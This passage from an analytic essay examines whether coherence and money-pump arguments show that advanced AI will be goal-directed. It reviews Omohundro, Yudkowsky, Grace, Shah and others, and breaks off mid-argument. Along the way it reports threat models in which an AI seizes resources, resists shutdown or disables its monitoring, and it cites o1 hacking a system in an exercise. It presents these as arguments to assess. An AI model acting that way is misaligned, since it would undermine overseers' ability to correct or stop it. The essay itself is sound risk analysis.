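# Trivial and Substantive Readings of the Claim That AI Will Be Goal-Directed

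## The argument from rational coherence to AI with goals

In debates about the risks of advanced AI, people call a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely (Grace, 2021, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*). Several arguments for AI risk assume that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since a system that pursues nothing has little reason to get in anyone's way. One defence of this assumption comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Its supporters observe that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it wants, and from this they predict that capable AI will pursue goals, possibly at our expense. Critics reply that the meaning of "maximizes expected utility" changes partway through the argument.

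### The basic terms

A *world state* is a snapshot of the world at one moment. For a thermostat that controls an electric heater, one world state is that the room is at 17 degrees and the heater is off. A *history* is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions: the room was at 17 degrees, the thermostat read 17, it switched the heater on, the room warmed to 19, and it switched the heater off. Different histories can end in the same world state. For example, the sun could have warmed the room to 19 degrees while the heater stayed off.

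A *policy* is a rule that gives the action a system takes after each possible history. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on if the latest reading is below 18 and off otherwise. A chess program has a policy in the same sense, although nobody could write it out that way.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those ranked better. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky assigns 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. He stresses that only the relations between the numbers matter, so multiplying them all by 9.2 leads to the same choices. The definition leaves open whether an "outcome" is a world state or an entire history.

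*Expected utility* is the average utility of an option's possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Suppose someone offers to take your apple and flip a coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. With Yudkowsky's numbers the offer is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so you should accept. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the general formula in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023):

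EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

Here *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the ways the world might be, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in each, and U(sₐ) is the utility of the outcome of doing *a* if the world is that way. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices always have the highest value on this formula. Bales notes that this could mean either that the system contains a utility function and calculates with it, or that it acts as if it did, whatever goes on inside. He uses the "as if" version because the difference doesn't matter for predicting behaviour.

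### How a trader loses three cents a round

A trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and she will pay a cent to act on any of these preferences. She starts with an apple. A stallholder offers her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. She accepts each trade because she prefers what he offers to what she has. She now has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Her preferences have not changed, so he can repeat the three trades, and after a hundred rounds she will have lost three dollars.

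Philosophers call this a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certain to be worse off. No utility function over the three fruits fits the trader's preferences, because it would have to give the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple, which would make the apple's number higher than itself. Any consistent ranking would protect her. Leaving ties aside, there are six, and nothing in the example favours one over another. Yudkowsky, who tells the story with pizza toppings, makes the same point.

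The loss can occur without a swindler or an exchange of money. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel.

Circular preferences show only why an agent needs a ranking. Maximizing *expected* utility also requires a reason to weight outcomes by their probabilities, and Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on gambles, to provide one. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality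 gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

Someone with these preferences can also lose money for certain. In one example, he gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, he gets either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on a switch that starts at the certain million. Before the flip, he prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so he pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, he now prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move it back. He ends up one cent worse off on heads, and two cents worse off on tails, than if he had left the switch alone. Yudkowsky describes such demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. The proofs, of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's is the best known,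 start from axioms about preference that themselves need defending.

### The argument in five steps

Omohundro (2008) applied this reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Yudkowsky later developed it. Their combined reasoning and the conclusion people commonly draw from it are as follows.

1. If an agent is incoherent, meaning that its choices do not fit any expected utility calculation, then some series of choices will make it lose by its own lights.
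2. A sufficiently capable AI will not lose in ways that humans can see.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI will look to humans like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous unless someone has designed their utility functions with great care. They gather resources and resist anyone who tries to switch them off.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous unless someone has designed it with great care.

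The list combines steps from several sources. Omohundro carries the argument through to the danger, but he begins by defining an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal. Yudkowsky's essay contains only the first three steps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that authors who have argued that an AI will be a maximizer typically go on to argue that it will seek power and resist shutdown.

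Omohundro argues from competition and self-improvement that capable AI will not visibly lose. Business rivals and competing species exploit each other's irrationalities, which pushes economies and evolution towards more rational behaviour, but only where someone is currently doing the exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could also remove weaknesses that no one has yet found, if this does not take too many resources. Yudkowsky's version depends less on self-modification. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Arbital, 2015) argues that strong and general optimization should remove any incoherence so easy to compute that humans could predict it. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but claims that we will not be able to detect the incoherence that remains.

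Bales thinks the claim is still too strong. Company boards work under heavy competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the trader's pattern. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each of them may have a consistent ranking, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Firms keep majority voting anyway, presumably because nobody exploits them with a money pump or because its benefits outweigh the risk. Making an AI immune to money pumps also takes effort that could go into, say, improving its understanding of the stock market, where a better-informed rival could take its money without any money pump. Bales concludes that optimization pushes AI towards coherence, most of all in situations it often meets, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. This weaker claim seems to me about right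 as a summary of his evidence.

The conclusion about how such an AI will look is modest, as Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator shows. Robert wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Unless he spends as if a life had some consistent price, he could save more people with the same money. But suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a price at all. Similarly, an observer who fits a utility function to an AI's choices learns little about what is going on inside it.

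The next step in the argument introduces the danger. Omohundro illustrates it with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More computing power and materials would help it play, so it will try to get them, even if they belong to someone else. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

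### Equivocation, and a test for it

An argument equivocates when a key term means one thing in one premise and something different in another. A crude example is the argument that every law needs a legislature to pass it, and falling stones obey a law, so some legislature passed the law that falling stones obey. Both premises sound true only because "law" means a statute in the first and a regularity of nature in the second. If it means a statute in both, the premise about stones is false, and if it means a regularity of nature in both, the premise about legislatures is false.

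The argument supports its conclusion only if a single reading of the key term makes every premise true. A reader can test this by choosing a reading, writing it out in full wherever the term occurs, and checking each premise again. If no reading passes, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

On a *trivial reading*, a claim about an AI's behaviour is true whatever the AI does and so predicts nothing, while on a *substantive reading* it rules out some behaviour and so could be false.

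The phrase "expected utility maximizer" also has a trivial and a substantive reading. On the trivial reading, it means a system whose behaviour fits some utility function over outcomes, including whole histories. The claim that capable AI will look like a maximizer is then true, but it is true of everything else too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), crediting the researcher Rohin Shah, notes that a utility function could rate whatever the system did above every alternative. The claim that maximizers are dangerous is false on this reading, because a robot that twitches on the floor for ever is a maximizer, as is a program that always picks the option labelled "A", and neither has any use for more resources. On the substantive reading, a maximizer favours certain future world states and does whatever makes them more likely. The claim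 about danger is then a serious one, but the money pumps no longer support the claim that capable AI will be a maximizer. The program that always picks "A" favours no future state of the world, and no series of trades leaves it worse off by its own standards, because it does not value fruit or cents. The meaning of "maximizer" therefore shifts between step 3 and step 4, from "some utility function fits what it does" to "it wants the world to be a certain way".

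The shift is easy to miss in the fruit trader example because listeners assume that the trader wants fruit and money and does not care which fruit she holds when. Bales observes that without this assumption, one could say that she valued a cherry at the first trade, a banana at the second and an apple at the third, and got what she paid for. The example is persuasive because listeners have already assumed something substantive about what she wants.

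Omohundro and Yudkowsky need not have made this mistake. Omohundro defines his systems as having goals from the start, so his argument, if it works, shows how systems with goals will behave but leaves open which systems will have them. Yudkowsky says outright that coherence doesn't determine what to value. The equivocation arises when a reader combines the certainty of the mathematics from one part of the discussion with the picture of a scheming chess robot from another. To repair the argument, we would need a *bridging premise*, a further assumption linking the trivial claim to the substantive one, such as the assumption that developers will train AI systems to bring about particular results in the world.

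### What the wording decides

The choice of reading determines what evidence bears on the claim that AI will be goal-directed. Suppose engineers test a powerful system in thousands of situations where it could avoid shutdown without giving anything up, and it never does. On the trivial reading, these tests don't count against the claim that the system maximizes expected utility, because some utility function ranks accepting shutdown above everything else. The claim would also have survived if the system had resisted every time. On the substantive reading, the tests matter a good deal, because a system that always lets people switch it off is probably not pursuing a far-off state of the world that it needs to be running to bring about, unless it expects to do better by waiting.

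The relevant expertise changes as well. Someone who thinks a theorem has shown that capable AI will have dangerous goals will look for a flaw in the theorem, and may find none. Bales argues that the useful work is instead to find plausible limits on the utility functions that future AI could have. He suggests that future systems may be recognisable descendants of current ones, in which case studies of current training methods are evidence about them. He also suggests that there may be general reasons to expect relatively simple utility functions, such as the computation that complex ones would require. Either approach gives up the appeal of the original argument, which was that it allowed a forecast about AI from almost no assumptions about how people will build it.

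Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the fact that any behaviour fits some utility function as evidence that AI will be safe, when it only refutes one argument that AI will be dangerous. AI Impacts accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, but still expects systems with something like preferences to face pressure to become more coherent, and probably more goal-directed as a result. It considers the strength of that pressure unclear.

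## Say which sense of "goal-directed" is meant

The term "goal-directed" is ambiguous in much the same way as "maximizer". An engineer might call a thermostat goal-directed because it keeps a room warm. Someone who fears an AI takeover might reserve the term for a system that would buy a power station to keep the room warm. Writers on AI risk use it in at least five senses:

1. *Representable*: some utility function fits everything the system does, which is the trivial reading of "maximizer".
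2. *Consistent*: the system's choices among a list of outcomes, written down beforehand, fit one utility function over that list.
3. *Goal-predicted*: attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do.
4. *Goal-representing*: the system contains a representation of a goal and searches for ways to reach it.
5. *Long-range*: the system pursues the same outcomes over long periods and across different situations.

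A system can be goal-directed in one sense and not in another, as four familiar examples show.

| Sense | Rock | Thermostat | Chess engine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Representable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Consistent | It makes no choices | Yes, over temperatures | Roughly, over win, draw and loss | Unknown until someone tests a list |
| 3. Goal-predicted | No | Barely | Yes | Often, within a task |
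| 4. Goal-representing | No | No | Yes | At least in its written plans |
| 5. Long-range | No | No | No | Within a task; beyond it, open |

### What would show each sense absent

Nothing could show that a system is not representable, so even the rock qualifies.

Consistency can fail, as it does in the fruit trader's circular preferences and, if the list of options includes gambles, in the Allais pattern. An observer has to fix the list before seeing the choices, because adding "a banana at the second trade" afterwards could explain away any circle. A thermostat that heats below 70°F and cools above 74°F fits a ranking with the middle band on top, although it will burn any amount of fuel to get there. A chess engine short on computing time may blunder away a won game, but that is a mistake about which move wins, not evidence that it ranks losing above winning. For a coding agent, the list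 might be "bug fixed", "bug hidden by an altered test" and "bug left alone". A tester would offer each pair many times in different wordings and look for circles.

A system is not goal-predicted if some other description predicts its behavior equally well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting things by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Gravity is enough to predict a falling rock. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contrasts the rock with an object that keeps changing course around ravines until it reaches the bottom of the mountain. People would start to say that this object behaved as if it wanted to be lower. We can predict the thermostat better from its two switching rules than from a goal. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater will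 keep running in a sweltering house, which someone who thought its goal was a comfortable room would not expect.

It can be hard to tell whether a goal or a fixed script better predicts an animal's behavior. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it outside while she inspected the burrow, and then come out to fetch it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and he reported the same result forty times. A fixed script predicts this better than the goal of feeding her young does. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in, which the goal predicts better.

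Someone who cannot predict any move by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can still predict that they will lose to it. A programmer who asks a coding agent to repair a failing test can expect it to try again if its first attempt fails, without knowing what code it will write. Whether attributing a goal helps depends on who is predicting, since a person with the program and unlimited computing time could simply run it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This may go too far. A claim that a system is goal-predicted can be tested once its author specifies which rival description the goal must predict better than and how much computing the predictor may use. Formal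 measures of this sense are meant to specify both.

Goal-representing is close to what students of animal behaviour mean by "goal-directed". *Goal attributions in biology* describes their debate over whether non-human animals are capable of behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal state. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar water. An experimenter makes it ill after it drinks sugar water elsewhere, then returns it to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing is probably a habit triggered by the lever. If it presses much less from the start, it seems to represent the sugar water as the goal of pressing.

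The thermostat fails this kind of test. *The Road to Wanting* observes that a thermostat doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from results, and that the simplest kind is a strip of two metals that bends with heat and trips a switch. Stockfish passes the test. It combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions, as World Chess' *Chess Stockfish* explains, and if a programmer reversed the evaluation, the same search would look for ways to lose. A coding agent receives its goal in words and can write out a plan and revise it, but it is harder to establish how much searching goes on inside the network beyond what appears in the text.

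A system is not long-range if it drops an outcome when the game or task ends, or passes up easy ways to promote it in unfamiliar settings. A thermostat may work for decades, but it does one thing in one place. Stockfish's objective concerns the current game, whereas Omohundro's chess robot aims to go on playing. In coding agents, the next user's request normally replaces the last one's. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* grants that AI systems can represent goals and act on them, even goals of survival. But it argues that drives like those of living things don't emerge by default, because developers train systems to do well on tasks, and the system's own persistence is not part of that objective. This argument is about where drives come from, so it doesn't settle how any particular agent behaves. Training on long tasks might still reward a system for keeping itself running as a means to finishing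 them.

### Grace's two gaps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, criticises an argument for AI risk that has several premises. One is that superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and coherence arguments may imply that systems with some goal-directedness will acquire more. Another is that the goals of such systems will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. Grace doubts that these premises are about the same property. The kind of goal-directedness that the economy rewards or training produces may differ from the "zealous drive to control the universe" that makes most goals deadly.

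A utility maximizer would seek more resources, at least under many of the utility functions it might have, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot does. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably rivals.

Weaker kinds of goal-directedness don't have this consequence. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. Exact utility maximization takes too much computation, so she counts every real agent, including us, as a pseudo-agent at best. She places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is a little further along. A system that keeps your room at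 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire is far along. Humans may not be very far along, but she finds us enough like maximizers to be alarming. She also suspects that there are several spectrums, because a tendency to make oneself more coherent differs from consistency in evaluating options.

Her example of a weak pseudo-agent is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move north". Its designers could arrange the reflexes so that the house reliably ends up tidy. The machine would not search for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes happened to change the machine's design. It could therefore be goal-predicted within the house without being goal-representing or long-range.

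Grace then asks how far along the spectrum each pressure would push a system. Customers want goal-directed AI because it saves them from working out the strategy themselves, and a maximizer would save them more of this work than a weak pseudo-agent. But if maximizers are hard to use without great destruction, customers will also have smaller problems whenever a system pursues a slightly wrong objective too hard. She expects the market to favour an intermediate level of agency, probably somewhat more than is good for society because some of the harm falls on people other than the customers. As minor evidence, she adds that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She only guesses that machine learning produces something closer to the reflex machine, at least in 2022 systems.

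Coherence arguments favour utility maximization in particular, but Grace isn't sure a system correcting itself would arrive there. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it is now indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

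The other gap is quantitative. Suppose there is some pressure towards goal-directedness, and that a utility maximizer would cause a disaster while a rock would not. Nobody can say whether the pressure will lead to disaster within a given time without measuring how strong it is and how goal-directed a system must be to cause a disaster. An argument that only identifies pressures is therefore incomplete, even if it identifies them correctly.

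Grace describes how the world might look if each gap matters. In one picture, AI systems trade shares and try to make Walmart profitable, planning and forecasting as a person in that job would, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. In the other, most demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E that transform an input without trying to change the world, and companies easily avoid agents. The second picture fits poorly now that companies compete to sell coding agents. The first is harder to dismiss, because an agent that works persistently at the task someone gives it is still a long way from the mining empire.

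### The replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call an AI goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective will be achieved. This definition doesn't involve utility maximization. They expect people to build such systems because people have objectives. If an AI only suggests plans and humans carry them out, the definition applies to the humans and the AI together. Jenner and Treutlein think such systems will probably represent their goals explicitly, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

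By this definition a good thermostat is goal-directed, so they attribute the danger to the difficulty of the objective. They agree that a weak pseudo-agent could safely drive a car from one place to another. But if all of humanity is currently unable to achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, use new and strange methods. They expect most of these methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make the objectives harder. An AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election might be harmless, but winning becomes harder once the other party has one too.

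This reply partly closes the gap, because customers will pay for results that nobody can yet achieve and the reflex machine cannot supply them. However, a route can be new without being strange. A program could design a drug no chemist had thought of without needing money or deceiving anyone. The claim that most new routes involve seizing resources needs separate support, and Jenner and Treutlein say that their view of the hardest objectives rests on fuzzy intuitions rather than crisp quantitative arguments.

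They answer the point about market incentives more convincingly. They agree that people will not knowingly deploy AI that leads to bad outcomes, but people may fail to notice those outcomes, or their safety techniques may work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail. The restraint Grace expects from the market depends on customers being able to see warnings.

Other readers of Grace's essay responded to her fruit example by arguing that a self-modifying AI could make many repairs quickly, so a single failed repair would matter little. They said it would stop only when it saw nothing worth changing, and since it would be smarter than us, it would look coherent to us too. If superhuman AI arises this way, the argument supports consistency, but it doesn't show which outcomes the AI would be consistent about, since even the program that always picks "A" has nothing to repair. The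 argument also doesn't apply to a machine with no tendency to modify itself, so its relevance depends largely on whether superhuman AI comes from rapid self-modification or from an economy of ordinary systems that build their successors.

A simpler reply is that an agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to be dangerous. Humans aren't maximizers, and we have driven many species to extinction. Grace concedes much of this in remarking that humans are alarming enough. But humans are long-range agents who keep their aims from one year to the next, carry them into new situations, and build institutions that outlast them. The comparison supports worry about AI systems that do the same, but gives less reason to worry about systems that stop when the task is done.

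### Does Stockfish want to win?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the word "want" to make its case. Its third chapter argues that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the online supplement, explains that this doesn't require human-style desires or feelings, only that the AI behave as though it wants things. Such an AI will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. As The Hinternet quotes it, the book answers "That's between you and your dictionary" to the question of whether Stockfish wants to win at chess.

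This is reasonable as a remark about chess. Whether we call Stockfish's behavior "wanting" has no effect on the game, and two people who disagree only about that word may still agree that Stockfish will defend its king, punish mistakes and win nearly every game.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, objects that the book treats computation as agency and so "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". The post says that a computer follows simple instructions, and rightly adds that our inability to understand complicated results is no evidence of desires. It also holds that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI would be a property of its training and no evidence of independent agency, but this doesn't make the behaviour any less effective. Stockfish wins chess games even though it only follows instructions. Commenters pointed out that brains may also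 do nothing beyond computation, in which case the objection would show that people don't want anything either.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against this line of thought in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the supplement. When asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world chess champion, the reigning champion Garry Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because "a machine will always remain a machine". In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. The story is a good reply to anyone who argues that a machine can't do something because of what it is made of, but it doesn't show which outcomes a machine will pursue.

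An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet instead accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of something close to a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that AI systems are likely to develop malign intentions, and the modest one is that it doesn't matter whether they have intentions at all. The essay accepts that Yudkowsky has never promoted the idea that machines are about to awaken, but says that much of the book's argument makes sense only if they do, because whether an AI is conscious or really wants things matters for predicting its behavior.

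The charge fails as far as consciousness is concerned. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* Yudkowsky and Soares call consciousness a separate topic, guess that superintelligence doesn't require it, and add that their argument doesn't depend on the guess. Two AI systems that would act identically in every situation are equally dangerous, even if only one of them has experiences. If consciousness did change what an AI does, a critic could describe the change in behaviour and argue about that. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib says explicitly that readers can take all his talk of an AI's fears and beliefs as metaphor, because an AI that is agentic and can carry out complex courses of action to maximize its objective will act as if it had them. The real assumption here is that the AI is agentic.

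The essay doesn't identify a related retreat, which concerns the scope of goals. The supplement's definition of wanting is closest to the goal-predicted sense, with an emphasis on getting around obstacles. *The Road to Wanting* adds a reason to expect the goal-representing sense as well. A driver who has memorized "sharp left at the gas station" can follow one route, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan new ones. The page argues that even a little planning helps, so evolution kept adding more, and minds gradually became more "wantlike." This is a good argument that capable systems will plan. But the agents in its examples get better at finding means while their ends stay narrow. A beaver may look for different twigs when the first ones break, but its aim is still a dam that doesn't leak.

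The book's conclusion depends on the long-range sense of "goal-directed". *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, which discusses the AI in the book's fictional scenario, summarises the chapters as arguing that more intelligent AIs take their own initiative and pursue their own ends, that those ends will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and that the differences will be enough to make the AIs prefer a world without us. An AI with that preference cares about the state of the world far beyond its current task. Stockfish is goal-predicted and goal-representing, but it has no preference about whether humans exist, so it is not goal-directed in the long-range sense. The supplement makes a similar point about Deep Blue, which steered the chessboard but did not pursue the fame its engineers wanted. So "between you and your dictionary" is a fair answer to someone asking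 about feelings, but a poor one to someone asking how far an AI's wants extend, because different answers to that question predict different behaviour.

The book's evidence from real AI systems has the same limit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, a reader's review, quotes the book's account of OpenAI's model o1, which hacked a computer system when prompted to: "It behaved as if it wanted to succeed." Persistence of that kind is evidence that the model was goal-predicted during the exercise. The word "want" makes it easy to infer more. *Human wanting*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that our concept of wanting comes from familiarity with human wanting, and we expect a person who wants something badly to keep wanting it beyond a single occasion.

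In an earlier post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares tries to connect persistence on a task to wider aims. He argues that doing well on long, difficult problems requires continuing to pursue a target despite many obstacles, which looks from the outside like wanting. He then claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system trained to hit one target may do so by wanting other things. Humans, for example, want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in our ancestors' environment those wants led to many descendants. If AI training works this way, a system could finish its tasks to serve ends beyond them.

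Critics of the post described a system that would solve long problems without such ends. Engineers could give the same AI a new goal for every task, as a manager gives assignments to an employee who never thinks past the current one. Only the manager would be concerned with the long term. Defenders answered that this AI would still count as wanting things, and that the post claimed no more than that. Their answer is consistent with the supplement's definition, but it gives up the step that the book's conclusion depends on, since an AI that wants only what its current instructions specify has no ends of its own that would make it prefer a world without us. We can't determine from definitions or from Stockfish whether training tends to produce an AI like the employee or one more like our ancestors, because that is a question about AI development.

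## Test whether the claim rules out any behaviour

We can test a reading of the claim by listing the things the system could do and crossing out each one the reading forbids. If nothing is crossed out, the reading is trivial. For the claim that capable AI will maximize expected utility, the answer depends on what the utility function may assign numbers to.

### A utility function for any policy

In 2018 Rohin Shah published a construction that turns any system into an expected utility maximizer.

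1. Start from the system's policy, which gives its action after each possible history.
2. For every history *h* and action *a*, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the utility over all the steps of the run.

The reward at each step is at most 1, and the system receives 1 at every step, so no other policy could get a higher total reward in the same number of steps. This holds however the world responds, so it doesn't matter what probabilities the system assigns. The policy doesn't have to be clever or have any purpose.

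The construction goes wrong if a run can end early. Imagine a robot on a desk, three steps from the left edge, whose policy is always to step left. It earns 1 for each step left, so it earns 3 before it falls off. A second robot steps right once and then steps left until it falls. It earns nothing for the first step and 4 for the rest. The first robot therefore fails to maximize the utility function built from its own policy. A robot that did maximize it would keep backing away from the edge so that it could go on stepping left.

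One of Shah's commenters proposed a fix in which a system's utility stays at 0 for the rest of the run once it departs from the policy. Under this rule, the robot that steps right first earns 0, and the robot that walks off the desk earns 3, the highest total available. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either version works.

The commenter co-wrote the paper that Shah credits with the idea, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018). It proposes training AI with a reward model, a second system that learns from human feedback how to score behaviour. To show that a suitable reward function exists, Leike and colleagues imagine the set of all histories in which the AI avoids a list of known failures, such as disabling its own monitoring. If that set isn't empty, good behaviour is optimal for an AI rewarded every few steps if and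 only if its history so far belongs to the set. They call this example trivial, and go on to ask whether a real reward model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. The same proof would work for a set of histories in which the AI disables its monitoring every day.

### Eight ways to twitch

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose it twitches left (L) or right (R) three times and then stops. There are eight possible sequences, and the repaired construction gives a utility function for each. The table shows the totals under two of these functions, built from robots that twitch LRL and RRR.

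| Sequence | Total under the LRL function | Total under the RRR function |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1 | 0 |
| LLR | 1 | 0 |
| LRL | 3 | 0 |
| LRR | 2 | 0 |
| RLL | 0 | 1 |
| RLR | 0 | 1 |
| RRL | 0 | 2 |
| RRR | 0 | 3 |

Each function has a single best sequence, the one it came from. The other six sequences have functions that work the same way. So the claim "this robot maximizes expected utility" rules out none of the eight. By comparison, "this robot never twitches the same way twice in a row" rules out six, leaving only LRL and RLR.

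One reader worried that the robot might seize resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah answered that a robot with a random number generator wired to its motors won't do this. The robot isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down, we can say that it was maximizing a utility function on which breaking at that exact moment was best. Ronny Fernandez, in a reply to Shah, compares this sort of theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Nobody can write out the robot's utility function without already knowing the twitches, so the function doesn't help predict them.

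The common warning that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe also changes meaning if utility functions range over histories. Shah points out that such a function could be slightly wrong by giving a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. Maximizing it would lead at worst to a sore toe. The warning makes sense for functions that get a large concept wrong, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, but these are a small and special subset of the possible functions.

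The commenter who repaired the construction thought that physical limits might save much of the original argument. An AI that responded arbitrarily to every history would need a look-up table larger than the universe. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible records after 300 steps, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any AI that people can build must therefore have a more orderly policy. Shah broadly agreed, but replied that the twitching robot would be easy to build. Physical limits therefore rule out most policies, but the ones that remain may not pursue anything.

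### When two apples are the same outcome

Section 1 showed that no ranking of the three fruits fits the fruit trader's preferences, and her payments lead to the same contradiction. Let A, B and C be the values, in cents, she puts on an apple, a banana and a cherry, and suppose she values only the fruit she holds and the money in her purse. Her three trades then require C − 1 > A, B − 1 > C and A − 1 > B. Adding these inequalities gives A + B + C − 3 > A + B + C, so 0 > 3. On this assumption, the claim that she maximizes expected utility is false, so the claim does rule out some behaviour.

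The contradiction depends on the assumption about money as well as the one about fruit. If she liked getting poorer, she would prefer an apple and three fewer cents to the apple she started with, and her trades would make sense.

Now suppose that she values histories. She can bring about four of them, depending on when she stops: she keeps her apple, trades for the cherry, goes on to the banana, or makes all three trades. Let their utilities be 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each trade then moves her to a history she prefers. Her preferences no longer form a contradictory circle, because "an apple she never traded" and "an apple she got back after three trades" are different outcomes. She still pays three cents to end up with an apple, and only the observer's list of outcomes has changed.

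### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, argues that neither way of listing outcomes supports Yudkowsky's prediction. The standard axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, among options of which only one will happen. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what observers will see an agent do over time, so applying the axioms to it requires extending the definition of coherence. Ngo considers two ways to do this.

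Outcomes might be whole trajectories, meaning ways the universe could play out from beginning to end. Ngo imagines an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. On this reading, the agent simply values going round in a circle, and no series of choices could show that an agent was incoherent. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so he can't have meant trajectories.

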